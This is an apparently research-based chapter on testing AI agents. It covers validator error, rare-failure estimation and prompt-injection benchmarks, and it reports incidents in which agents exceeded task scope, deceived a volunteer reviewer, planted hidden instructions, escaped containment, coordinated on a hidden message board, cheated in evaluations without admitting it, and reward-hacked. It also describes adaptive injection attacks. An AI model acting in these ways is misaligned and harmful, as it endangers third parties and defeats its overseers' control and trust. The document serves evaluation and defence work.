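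Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked the validators by grading their explanations from 0 to 1, using the raw output and, for comparison, evidence from a successful run. Explanations for a verdict of success scored 0.70 for caution and 0.81 for how well they matched the evidence, while explanations for a verdict of failure scored 0.92 and 0.90. The validators thus seemed more likely to overstate a success than a failure.

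Lohrasbi and colleagues had no human verdicts to compare with, and the grader was a language model that could make mistakes, so these scores are not error rates. The study shows a likely direction of error, but not how often a validator approved a stage that had failed.

Even a moderate number of false approvals can make a profile point to the wrong stage. Suppose an agent really completes the first stage in 70 of 100 runs, and the validator approves those 70 plus 15 of the 30 failures. Of the 70 runs that really passed, 56 also complete the second stage, while none of the 15 false passes do. The profile changes as follows:

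| | Real result | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 70/100 (70%) | 85/100 (85%) |
| Stage 2, given stage 1 | 56/70 (80%) | 56/85 (66%) |
| End to end | 56/100 (56%) | 56/100 (56%) |

The second stage now looks weaker, although the agent fails more often at the first. The end-to-end rate stays correct only because the final check is correct in this example.

Evaluators can correct a recorded rate if people check a sample of the verdicts. Let t be the real success rate, s the share of real successes that the validator approves, and f the share of failures that it approves. Then

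recorded rate = s × t + f × (1 − t), so t = (recorded rate − f) / (s − f).

In the example, s is 1 and f is 0.5, so the real rate is (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 70%. A better solution is to have a separate program inspect the network itself, for example to check whether the agent has the access it reports.

Lohrasbi and colleagues also asked a panel of five language models to find the main cause of each agent's difficulties. In one setting, all five gave the same diagnosis for GPT-5.1, but only two supported the most common diagnosis for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The researchers used the best run from each model and setting, so their results don't show how common each problem is. In one of the two scenarios, no agent reached the last three of ten stages, and the researchers rightly left those entries blank.

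Even an accurate check of the final state can mislead testers if the agent cheated to reach it, meaning it acted outside the scope of the task. In July 2026, AISI found that every model it tested for this behavior tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. The models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and did not reliably admit it when asked. Testers therefore have to read what the agent did, or have another system check it, to know whether a completed step demonstrates the intended skill.

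### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In late July 2026, agents that AISI was testing exceeded the scope of a task and acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation that compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous requests.

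Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented identities and used them to pressure a volunteer code reviewer, who refused to approve the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems to find.

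AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the morning of July 28, three days after the behavior began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Investigators found no evidence of harm outside AISI, but AISI acknowledged that in several cases little besides human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome. For example, a member of the public who suspected that some code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment.

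Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. These counts are difficult to turn into a rate because the runs were not independent. The Wilson interval for Mythos 5 would be 11% to 35% if they were. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, so the evidence may amount to far fewer than nine separate cases.

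### Why it happened

AISI gave several causes. The agents had a difficult goal and kept looking for ways to reach it. Some prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe the task had no solution within the permitted scope. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, and their instructions did not prohibit deceiving people or using the internet for anything else. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models became more capable. It also had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran.

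The faulty prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI did not vary the possible causes one at a time, so the incident does not show how much each contributed. Comparing matched runs with and without the faulty prompt, in a sealed copy of the internet, would make this clearer.

AISI also found mixed evidence on whether the agents knew that their actions were real. This matters because an agent that thinks it is in a test may behave differently from one that does not.

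Experts disagreed about what the incident meant. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such events, since the systems hacked after testers had asked them to. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the testing organization Apollo Research, took the behavior more seriously because agents from several developers had repeatedly chosen routes that nobody had authorized, even though the companies had strong financial reasons to prevent this.

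AISI's account supports both points. The permissive setup made the actions possible, as Mitchell emphasized. But AISI had asked the agents to attack a simulated network, and deceiving a volunteer on an unrelated project went beyond that request. The incident shows that Mythos 5 could do this without specific instructions, but how likely it is to do so in ordinary use is unknown.

AISI has since built a test for this behavior. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this general kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Simulation lets testers repeat the conditions many times, which they could not responsibly do on the live internet.

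### Other tests that reached real systems

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent testing organization disclosed cases similar to AISI's on the same day in August.

Anthropic had four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. Anthropic says the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. Claude's actions are therefore weaker evidence that it is willing to attack real systems than they would be if it had known about the connection.

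Anthropic looked for further cases by scanning its records for signs of internet access and having Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding the known incidents is useful evidence that the search works, but four is a small sample. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker still if Anthropic designed the search with those four in mind.

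At OpenAI, agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Scientific American reports that the agents had used one of OpenAI's internal software systems as a message board, where they shared credentials and divided up work over several weeks. After OpenAI deleted the board, the agents built another. In response, OpenAI said it was isolating its test environments more strictly, restricting internet access and using more computing power to monitor the models' reasoning.

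Meta also disclosed that an error had given one of its models internet access during a test, and that the model had then exploited a weakness at another company.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had been treating different failures as the same. OpenAI's agents escaped containment, Anthropic and Meta connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. Martin saw a lack of monitoring in all of these cases. Stronger containment would have helped OpenAI, but it would not have prevented an incident in an evaluation that deliberately gave agents internet access.

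### Realism against containment

AISI left internet access open because a human attacker can search the web and download tools. An agent tested without that access may perform worse than it would in a criminal's hands, so the test could clear a model that is dangerous in use. Similarly, a test with the developers' filters switched on might miss what the model could do if someone got around them.

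Full internet access makes the test more realistic but puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. The danger also grows with the ability that testers are trying to measure, because a strong agent may do a lot of damage before anyone knows how strong it is.

After the incident, AISI began adding network controls to its ranges that let testers permit some connections and block others. It already used such controls in its other evaluations. Internet access now requires a specific justification, and AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run. It is also checking that each task can be solved in the intended way and searching past evaluations for similar behavior.

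Some of these controls may change the scores. If an agent fails because it could not download a tool, the result reflects the controls more than the agent's ability. Testers could supply copies of common tools inside the range and record every blocked request, then check which failures the restrictions might have caused.

Monitoring during a run affects realism less, provided that runs are stopped only when an agent leaves the permitted scope. Counting a stopped run as a failure could make a dangerous agent appear less capable, and excluding it would hide the behavior that testers most need to know about. Testers can instead use a stage-wise profile to record the last step the agent completed, and separately count the runs that ended because the agent left the permitted scope.

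Outside evaluators may also need to agree on rules with the developers whose models they test. OpenAI learned of the AISI incident on August 3, six days after AISI discovered it. OpenAI planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to agree on safer practices for high-risk tests. An Anthropic spokesperson called for shared standards for building and securing test environments. By October, AISI had published an update on the security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

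## Finding rare failures in driving and walking controllers

A search for failures can also measure how often they happen, if the testers know how common each test condition is in ordinary use. In an early example, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tested two kinds of simulated agent that had learned by trial and error. One drove a car around a track and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid body standing and failed if it fell. A typical driving agent crashed about once in 1,000 runs, and a typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000.

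### Why random testing takes so many runs

Testers who choose conditions at random need at least 1/ε runs to support a claim that the failure rate is below ε. For 95% confidence, they need about 3/ε runs with no failures.

Uesato and colleagues give the example of a carmaker that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is then worth deploying only if it causes less than one accident per 100 million miles. Showing this by random driving would take at least 100 million miles, or about 300 million for 95% confidence.

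Shorter tests often find nothing. A random test of 10,000 runs would have a 91% chance of finding none of the humanoid's falls. A test of 300,000 runs, more than the agent needed for its whole training, would still have a 7% chance of finding none.

Random testing is also a poor way to choose between reliable agents. The DeepMind group compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in its training. In the random test, 36 of them never fell, so the test could not rank those 36. Choosing the most recent version would not have solved the problem, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

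### Learning where failures are likely

Testers can use fewer runs by concentrating on starting conditions that are likely to cause a failure. The starting condition was the shape of the track for the car and the initial pose for the humanoid. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict f(x), the probability that the agent fails when it starts from condition x.

A predictor of this kind learns from examples of failure, and the finished agents produced too few. The researchers used records from earlier in training, when the agents failed much more often. They trained the predictor to take the starting condition and the stage of training and predict whether the run would end in failure. The records already existed, so this required no extra runs.

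The approach works best if the difficulty of a starting condition doesn't depend on the agent's skill. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) × h, where g depends only on the starting condition x and h only on the agent. An early agent that fails 100 times as often as the finished agent then provides 100 times as many failures for learning g. The predictor's estimate of h for the finished agent may be far off, but the predictor can still rank the starting conditions correctly.

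To find a failure, the program draws a batch of ordinary starting conditions, 1,000 for the car or 10,000 for the humanoid. It runs the agent only on the condition with the highest predicted probability of failure, then repeats this until the agent fails. Drawing and scoring the conditions takes very little computation compared with running the agent.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
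| Runs to first failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Time to first failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to first failure, with predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs to estimate the failure rate, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first-failure figures are medians over five agents. The last two rows give the number of runs after which 95% of estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate.

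The researchers also tried a simpler search, which reran the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. It took a median of 10,000 runs to make the humanoid fall, far fewer than random testing. However, one of the five humanoid agents no longer fell from any of those starting poses, and no driving agent crashed on the few old tracks suitable for the test. This search can therefore miss the remaining failures of an agent that has learned to handle the exact cases it once failed.

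### Correcting for the choice of conditions

An agent that falls once in 33 runs from the most dangerous poses does not have a failure rate of 3%. Importance sampling corrects for the choice of poses by giving less weight to failures in conditions that the test made more common. If p(x) is the probability of a starting condition in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure has the weight

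w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

With n runs, the estimate is

failure rate ≈ (w(x₁)c₁ + w(x₂)c₂ + … + w(xₙ)cₙ) / n,

where c is 1 for a run that failed and 0 for a run that succeeded.

Suppose 1% of tracks have a sharp bend. The car crashes on 10% of these and on 0.01% of the others, so its true failure rate is about 0.11%. A tester runs it 1,000 times, with half of the runs on tracks with sharp bends. A crash on one of these has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a crash on any other track has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the car crashes 50 times on sharp bends and never elsewhere, the estimate is

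50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%.

A random sample of 1,000 tracks would produce about one crash on average, and none at all a third of the time.

In about 5% of repetitions, the car also crashes on one of the 500 gentler tracks, which raises the estimate to about 0.3%. The estimate is therefore usually a little too low and occasionally much too high, but its average over many repetitions is the true rate of 0.11%.

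Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates average out to the true value, if every starting condition that occurs in ordinary use and can lead to failure has some chance of being tested. A tester who used only tracks with sharp bends would break this rule, and their estimates would average 0.1% no matter how many runs they did.

As long as the rule holds, a poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate is most precise when q(x) is proportional to p(x) × √f(x), where f is the true probability of failure. In the example, tracks with sharp bends would then make up 24% of the test instead of half.

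In practice, their program draws an ordinary starting condition and accepts it with probability √f(x), using the predictor's value for f. It counts each failure as 1/√f(x), averages over all runs, and multiplies the result by the mean of √f(x) over a large sample of ordinary starting conditions. The testers therefore need a way to draw from p(x) but not a formula for it.

### Finding a failure and estimating its rate

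Finding a failure requires only one weak spot, but estimating the failure rate requires runs that cover all the important ways to fail. If the predictor were perfect, the fastest search would repeatedly start from the most dangerous pose until the agent fell. These runs would reveal almost nothing about how often the agent falls from other poses.

This is why it took 33 runs to find a failure in the humanoid but 15,000 to get a good estimate. The predictor also reduced the number of runs less for estimation, by a factor of about 15 for driving and 34 for the humanoid, compared with 198 and 3,100 for finding a first failure.

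Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates because simulation made millions of runs practical. They established the true failure rates with 5 million random runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. Few developers could do that many runs on a physical robot.

### Do earlier agents fail in the same ways?

The predictor can learn only from the failures of earlier agents. If the finished humanoid often falls from a pose that its earlier versions handled well, the predictor will give that pose a low score, and the test will rarely include it. Most estimates of the failure rate will then be too low. The estimator may still be unbiased, but only because a few estimates will be far too high.

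The close match with the true rates suggests that this was not a serious problem for the driving and humanoid agents. For a new agent, testers would not have the true rate to compare with. Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside the guided one and using the random test's result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it does not help with a new failure that is too rare for the random test to find.

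New kinds of failure appear between versions of language models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1 and called "calculator hacking". It was a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in training without doing what its developers intended. A predictor trained on older models might have given it a low score.

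### Is the distribution of conditions known?

In the DeepMind simulations, the researchers decided how to generate the tracks and poses, so they knew how common each one was. On real roads, someone would have to measure how common each condition is. If 3% of real tracks had sharp bends instead of 1%, the car's true failure rate would be 0.31%, but the test would still give about 0.11%.

The distribution of starting conditions is especially hard to know for a language-model agent. A starting condition includes the user's request, the earlier conversation, the files the agent can open and the current state of its tools. The distribution also changes after release, as users find new uses for the agent and attackers change their methods in response to it.

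OpenAI approximates the distribution with past conversations. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to count several kinds of misbehavior in the replies. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Their forecasts of misbehavior rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

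The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better on behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where a developer most needs a forecast, and beat that assumption for 8 out of 11.

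### Is the simulator right?

Importance sampling corrects for the tester's choice of tracks, but not for errors in the simulator's model of the car. If simulated tires grip better than real ones, the tester may clear a controller that would fail in a real car. The same method could choose conditions for real test drives, where the savings would matter most because each run is expensive, but Uesato and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

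An unrealistic test environment was a bigger problem for OpenAI's forecasts than changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 reply both to older conversations and to conversations from its own release. They calculate that a perfectly realistic test environment would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5. Tool responses are particularly hard to reproduce because they depend on things outside the conversation, such as the contents of a database at that moment.

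All of these conversations came from ChatGPT, and the researchers excluded coding agents, business accounts and conversations with attached files. A developer launching a new kind of agent has no relevant past conversations, so the choice of test conditions could cause much larger errors.

### Searching for likely accidents

The DeepMind method chooses how a run starts, but many accidents depend on what happens later, such as a gust of wind or a faulty sensor reading. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid midair collisions.

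Likelihood matters because almost any controller will fail if conditions are bad enough. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment. A search that ignores likelihood might return many such cases, which are of little use to developers trying to improve the agent.

If s is the state of the simulation and x is the disturbance at each step, the goal is to maximize

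p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), provided that the run ends in failure.

A second agent, the adversary, chooses the disturbances. At each step it receives a reward of log p(x | s), which is lower for less likely disturbances. At the end, it receives a bonus if the controller has failed, or otherwise a penalty based on how far the controller was from failing, such as the distance by which two aircraft missed each other. The step rewards add up to the log probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so once the adversary can cause a failure, it gets more reward by finding a likelier one.

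Suppose one violent gust with a probability of 0.001 would cause a crash, and so would three moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of 0.2. The three moderate gusts have a combined probability of 0.2³ = 0.008, so the adversary would select them.

The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all sequences that end in a crash. This probability covers only one of them, and there may be thousands more. Lee and colleagues also note that this kind of search generally cannot prove that no failures exist.

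The researchers also developed a version of the method that looks for sequences in which a new system fails and an older one does not, which builds a matched baseline into the search itself. They used it to compare ACAS X with the system it was designed to replace. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the original method to cars. An adversary based on a deep neural network found failures more efficiently than the earlier search algorithm, and the failures it found were more likely to occur.

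Random tests can miss failures that an adversary can find. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) studied a neural network that steered a simulated plane along a taxiway using a camera on its wing. In 400 random runs, the plane was never more than about a meter from the center line after 20 seconds. An adversary then steered it more than 10 meters off center by changing each pixel by 2.8% of the brightness range in 26 consecutive camera images. With changes of 2.7% or less, the adversary found no failure.

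The two results are consistent because the random runs varied the clouds, the time of day and the plane's starting position but did not disturb the images. How much the failure matters depends on how often similar disturbances occur on real taxiways, which Julian and colleagues did not measure. They assumed that the size of a disturbance follows a bell curve, with small changes more likely than large ones. The software also chose each change to mislead the network as much as possible, and a puddle or skid mark would rarely have such a harmful pattern.

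### Stress-testing language models that drive

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to language models that drive a simulated car on a highway. The model reads a description of nearby traffic and chooses one of five actions, such as changing lanes or slowing down.

The researchers froze the simulation at one moment and let a search program alter the prompt. The program could remove data from a sensor, add noise, shuffle the details, leave out worked examples, or tell the model to drive cautiously or aggressively. These changes could produce 240 prompt settings. The model answered five times in each setting the program tried. The program received a reward when a change made the answers more varied or, in another version, more dangerous.

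Unlike the original method, this search did not consider how likely each change was, so losing a sensor that rarely fails counted the same as losing one that often does. The search could find a harmful combination of changes without showing whether a driver would ever encounter it. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest developers could add a penalty for unlikely sensor failures.

In a search of nearly all the settings, Llama 3.2 3B's five answers included at least three different actions in 60% of settings, compared with 52% for Dolphin 3.0 8B and 24% for Qwen 3 8B. These are small models, and varied answers are not necessarily unsafe, since slowing down and changing lanes might both avoid a collision. The researchers struggled to turn their results into prompts that consistently caused crashes in new situations.

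They also got similar percentages when they searched only a quarter of the settings, which they took as evidence that a partial search is enough. A random quarter would also give similar percentages on average, so the result supports testing fewer settings but does not show that the search was good at finding the worst ones.

### Five nines and artificial prompts

Engineers call a success rate of 99.999% "five nines". *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure such rates in language models with fewer runs. The researchers used templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differed in names and numbers. Every version was equally likely, so the researchers knew the distribution exactly.

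Their program starts with random versions of a problem and notes which ones the model gets wrong. Over ten rounds, it chooses the names and numbers that appear in the failures more often, then corrects for this shift by importance sampling. Uesato and colleagues had rejected this approach for the humanoid because its falls were too rare to learn from. It worked for the mathematics problems because failures were more frequent and often had something in common. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7.

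The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, but the median over 17 combinations of model and template was about five. The largest saving also depended on taking a majority vote over 16 answers to each problem, which removes most random errors and leaves the systematic ones. With four answers per problem, the saving on that template almost disappeared. An agent that acts on its first answer might therefore benefit little.

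Most of the failure rates in the study were also well above the 0.001% that five-nines reliability allows. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and a Qwen model 0.061%. Both have three-nines reliability, and the difference between them would not show up in an ordinary benchmark score.

Researchers can create an artificial distribution of prompts when the real one is unknown. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turned random numbers into text and measured how often the text made a model write an extremely long response. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

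Their method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as the product rule divides a task into stages. If 10% of prompts produce a response above a first length, 10% of those exceed a second length, and 20% of those exceed the target, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%. The method needs a measure with intermediate values, such as length, rather than a simple pass or fail. It produced an estimate from as few as 200 responses. Eshra and colleagues warn that their results are meant for comparing models under the same conditions and do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

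### Rare answers to a single prompt

A language model can also fail by chance on a prompt that it usually handles well. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. With normal random sampling and 10,000 attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer for 74% of the requests.

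To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers made a less safe version of each model by altering its internal activity as it generated text. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version. The less safe version serves a similar purpose to the earlier agents in the DeepMind study. This method reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20, so 500 could be enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

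In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by changing a model's weights directly. For the rarest events in the setting where results were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. These events concerned which tokens appeared in text from small models, not harmful actions by an agent.

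The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, an early language model, 95% of estimates fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true value. An estimate for a one-in-a-billion event could then be anywhere from one in 16 billion to about one in 60 million. That could still be accurate enough for a developer to tell whether to expect one failure a year or thousands.

The method is harder to use on long outputs because an answer's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token. If the original model gives each of 100 tokens 1.1 times the probability that the altered model does, the weight is 1.1^100, or about 14,000. A few such answers can dominate the estimate. This is a serious obstacle for testing agents on long tasks, since an agent may write many thousands of tokens in a single task.

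A precise estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request without trying to make it more effective. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer to one request rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700. The lower figure is uncertain because the researchers checked it with 10,000 ordinary samples, too few to confirm a probability that small. Still, the range shows why testers need many prompts.

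### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Anthropic researchers Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to forecast risks at a larger scale from many test queries. They measured the probability that each query would produce a harmful output, even if none had yet done so, and then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rose as the number of queries increased.

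If Q(n) is the probability threshold that only one query in n exceeds, the researchers found that −log Q(n) often falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then −log Q(n) has fallen by a quarter. If it falls by another quarter at each step, one query in 10,000 will have a probability above 0.6%, and one in 100,000 above 2.1%. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

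They used this method to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of up to 90,000 queries, using tests of 100 to 1,000 queries. In the misuse tests, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any useful harmful answer.

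Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output across all queries. In some cases this chance was high even though no single query was likely to produce one.

The forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and the researchers did not test what happens when the distributions differ. They also tested deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation. They expect the trend to continue at larger scales, but forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would require it to hold for a deployment a million times larger than the evaluation.

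## Planted instructions and attackers who adapt

An agent that handles email will eventually read a message from someone who wants to misuse it. Prompt injection is the use of text to make a language model act against the wishes of the people it works for. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file, and the agent reads them while working for someone else. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's messages, and one of them might contain an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and tries to override the developer's rules.

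These attacks work because a language model receives instructions and outside data as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. They can affect commercial products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let attackers use planted instructions to extract data without any action by the user.

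### How to specify an injection test

Many researchers start from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark from ETH Zurich with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel-booking service and the chat program Slack. The table specifies one test built from a pair of tasks described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

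| Part of the test | Example |
|---|---|
| User's task | Summarize unread emails and forward the summary to the team leader |
| Attacker's goal | Send the user's calendar to an outside server |
| What the attacker can write | Text at a marked place inside a realistic email |
| What the attacker can see | Nothing during the test, because the attack text is fixed in advance |
| Attempts allowed | One |
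| Check | A program inspects the final state of the simulated accounts |

A change in any row can change the score. For instance, an attacker who can see how the agent responds can improve the attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The most powerful attackers can inspect the model's internal workings, others see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and the weakest see only the text it produces. Someone who emails a stranger's agent may see even less.

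But the same attacker may be able to practice on a private copy of the agent. Nasr and colleagues mention an automated method that uses 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to refine a 20-token string. The attacker could then send that string to the victim once. A test plan should therefore count practice queries separately from attempts on the target.

The final check should examine what the agent did as well as what it wrote, since an agent could act on a suspicious message and then report that it had ignored it. *GreyZone* (2026), which sets 46 attack scenarios in ten independently developed applications, similarly found in two case studies that testers could not establish the outcome of an attack from individual replies alone.

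AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request from the user. If the agent cannot complete it when the user asks, a failed attack is no evidence that the agent resists planted instructions.

### The hijacking tests of January 2025

In January 2025, the US government's AI safety institute, now CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a study of how much AgentDojo's results depend on the attacks used. The institute tested an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. A hijacking counted as successful if the agent completed the attacker's task.

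The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff then worked with red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in the office workspace. They tested these attacks on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

The agent was the same in both measurements, so the increase came from the attacks. Running the old attacks more times would only have given a more precise estimate of the 11%. The new attacks were tested on separate tasks, so their success wasn't limited to the examples used to develop them. They also succeeded in the other three AgentDojo settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the application.

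CAISI also looked at how success varied across five attacker goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to copying the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%. Because the selection of goals was different, this figure does not mean that the new attacks had become less effective.

The average combined goals with very different success rates and consequences. Running a malicious program often succeeded and could give an attacker control of the user's computer. Stealing the files succeeded less often but could do far more damage than a harmless email. A developer would need the rate for each goal to decide which tools to restrict first.

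### From one attempt to many

When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. An attacker needs only one success, so pass@k is again the relevant measure. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attempts often depart from the pass@k formula, as the table shows. The first row comes from CAISI, the Opus 4.5 results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 results from VentureBeat. The last two rows come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

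| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | nearly 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
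| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is below the prediction in every row. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that attacks in CAISI's test could work in only 80% of scenarios, and that each attempt in those scenarios succeeded 71% of the time. A single attempt would then succeed 57% of the time overall, and at least one of 25 attempts would succeed in 80% of scenarios, as CAISI found. Further attempts would add almost nothing, because no attack could work in the remaining 20%.

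An average success rate of 1% per attempt can therefore lead to very different results when an attacker keeps trying. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed in about 63% of scenarios. If the attack always works in one scenario out of a hundred and never works in the others, 100 attempts will succeed in only 1% of scenarios.

Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts. It assumes a constant chance of success, but an attacker who learns from each failure may make the next attempt more effective. Defenders may also learn, and block a sender after several suspicious messages. Developers should measure success at several attempt counts instead of extrapolating from a single count.

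Dependence between attempts matters less when an attacker sends the same message to many people and doesn't care who falls for it. If each message has a 0.2% chance of success, 1,000 messages produce two successful attacks on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

### Published defenses against stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defenses. Some defenses were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful content from the model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

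Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks in repeated rounds. In each round, a person or program proposed several attack texts, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the promising ones to produce the next batch. The researchers ran this search in several ways, including with a language model that suggested changes and with a public contest of more than 500 people. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not simply exploited scoring errors.

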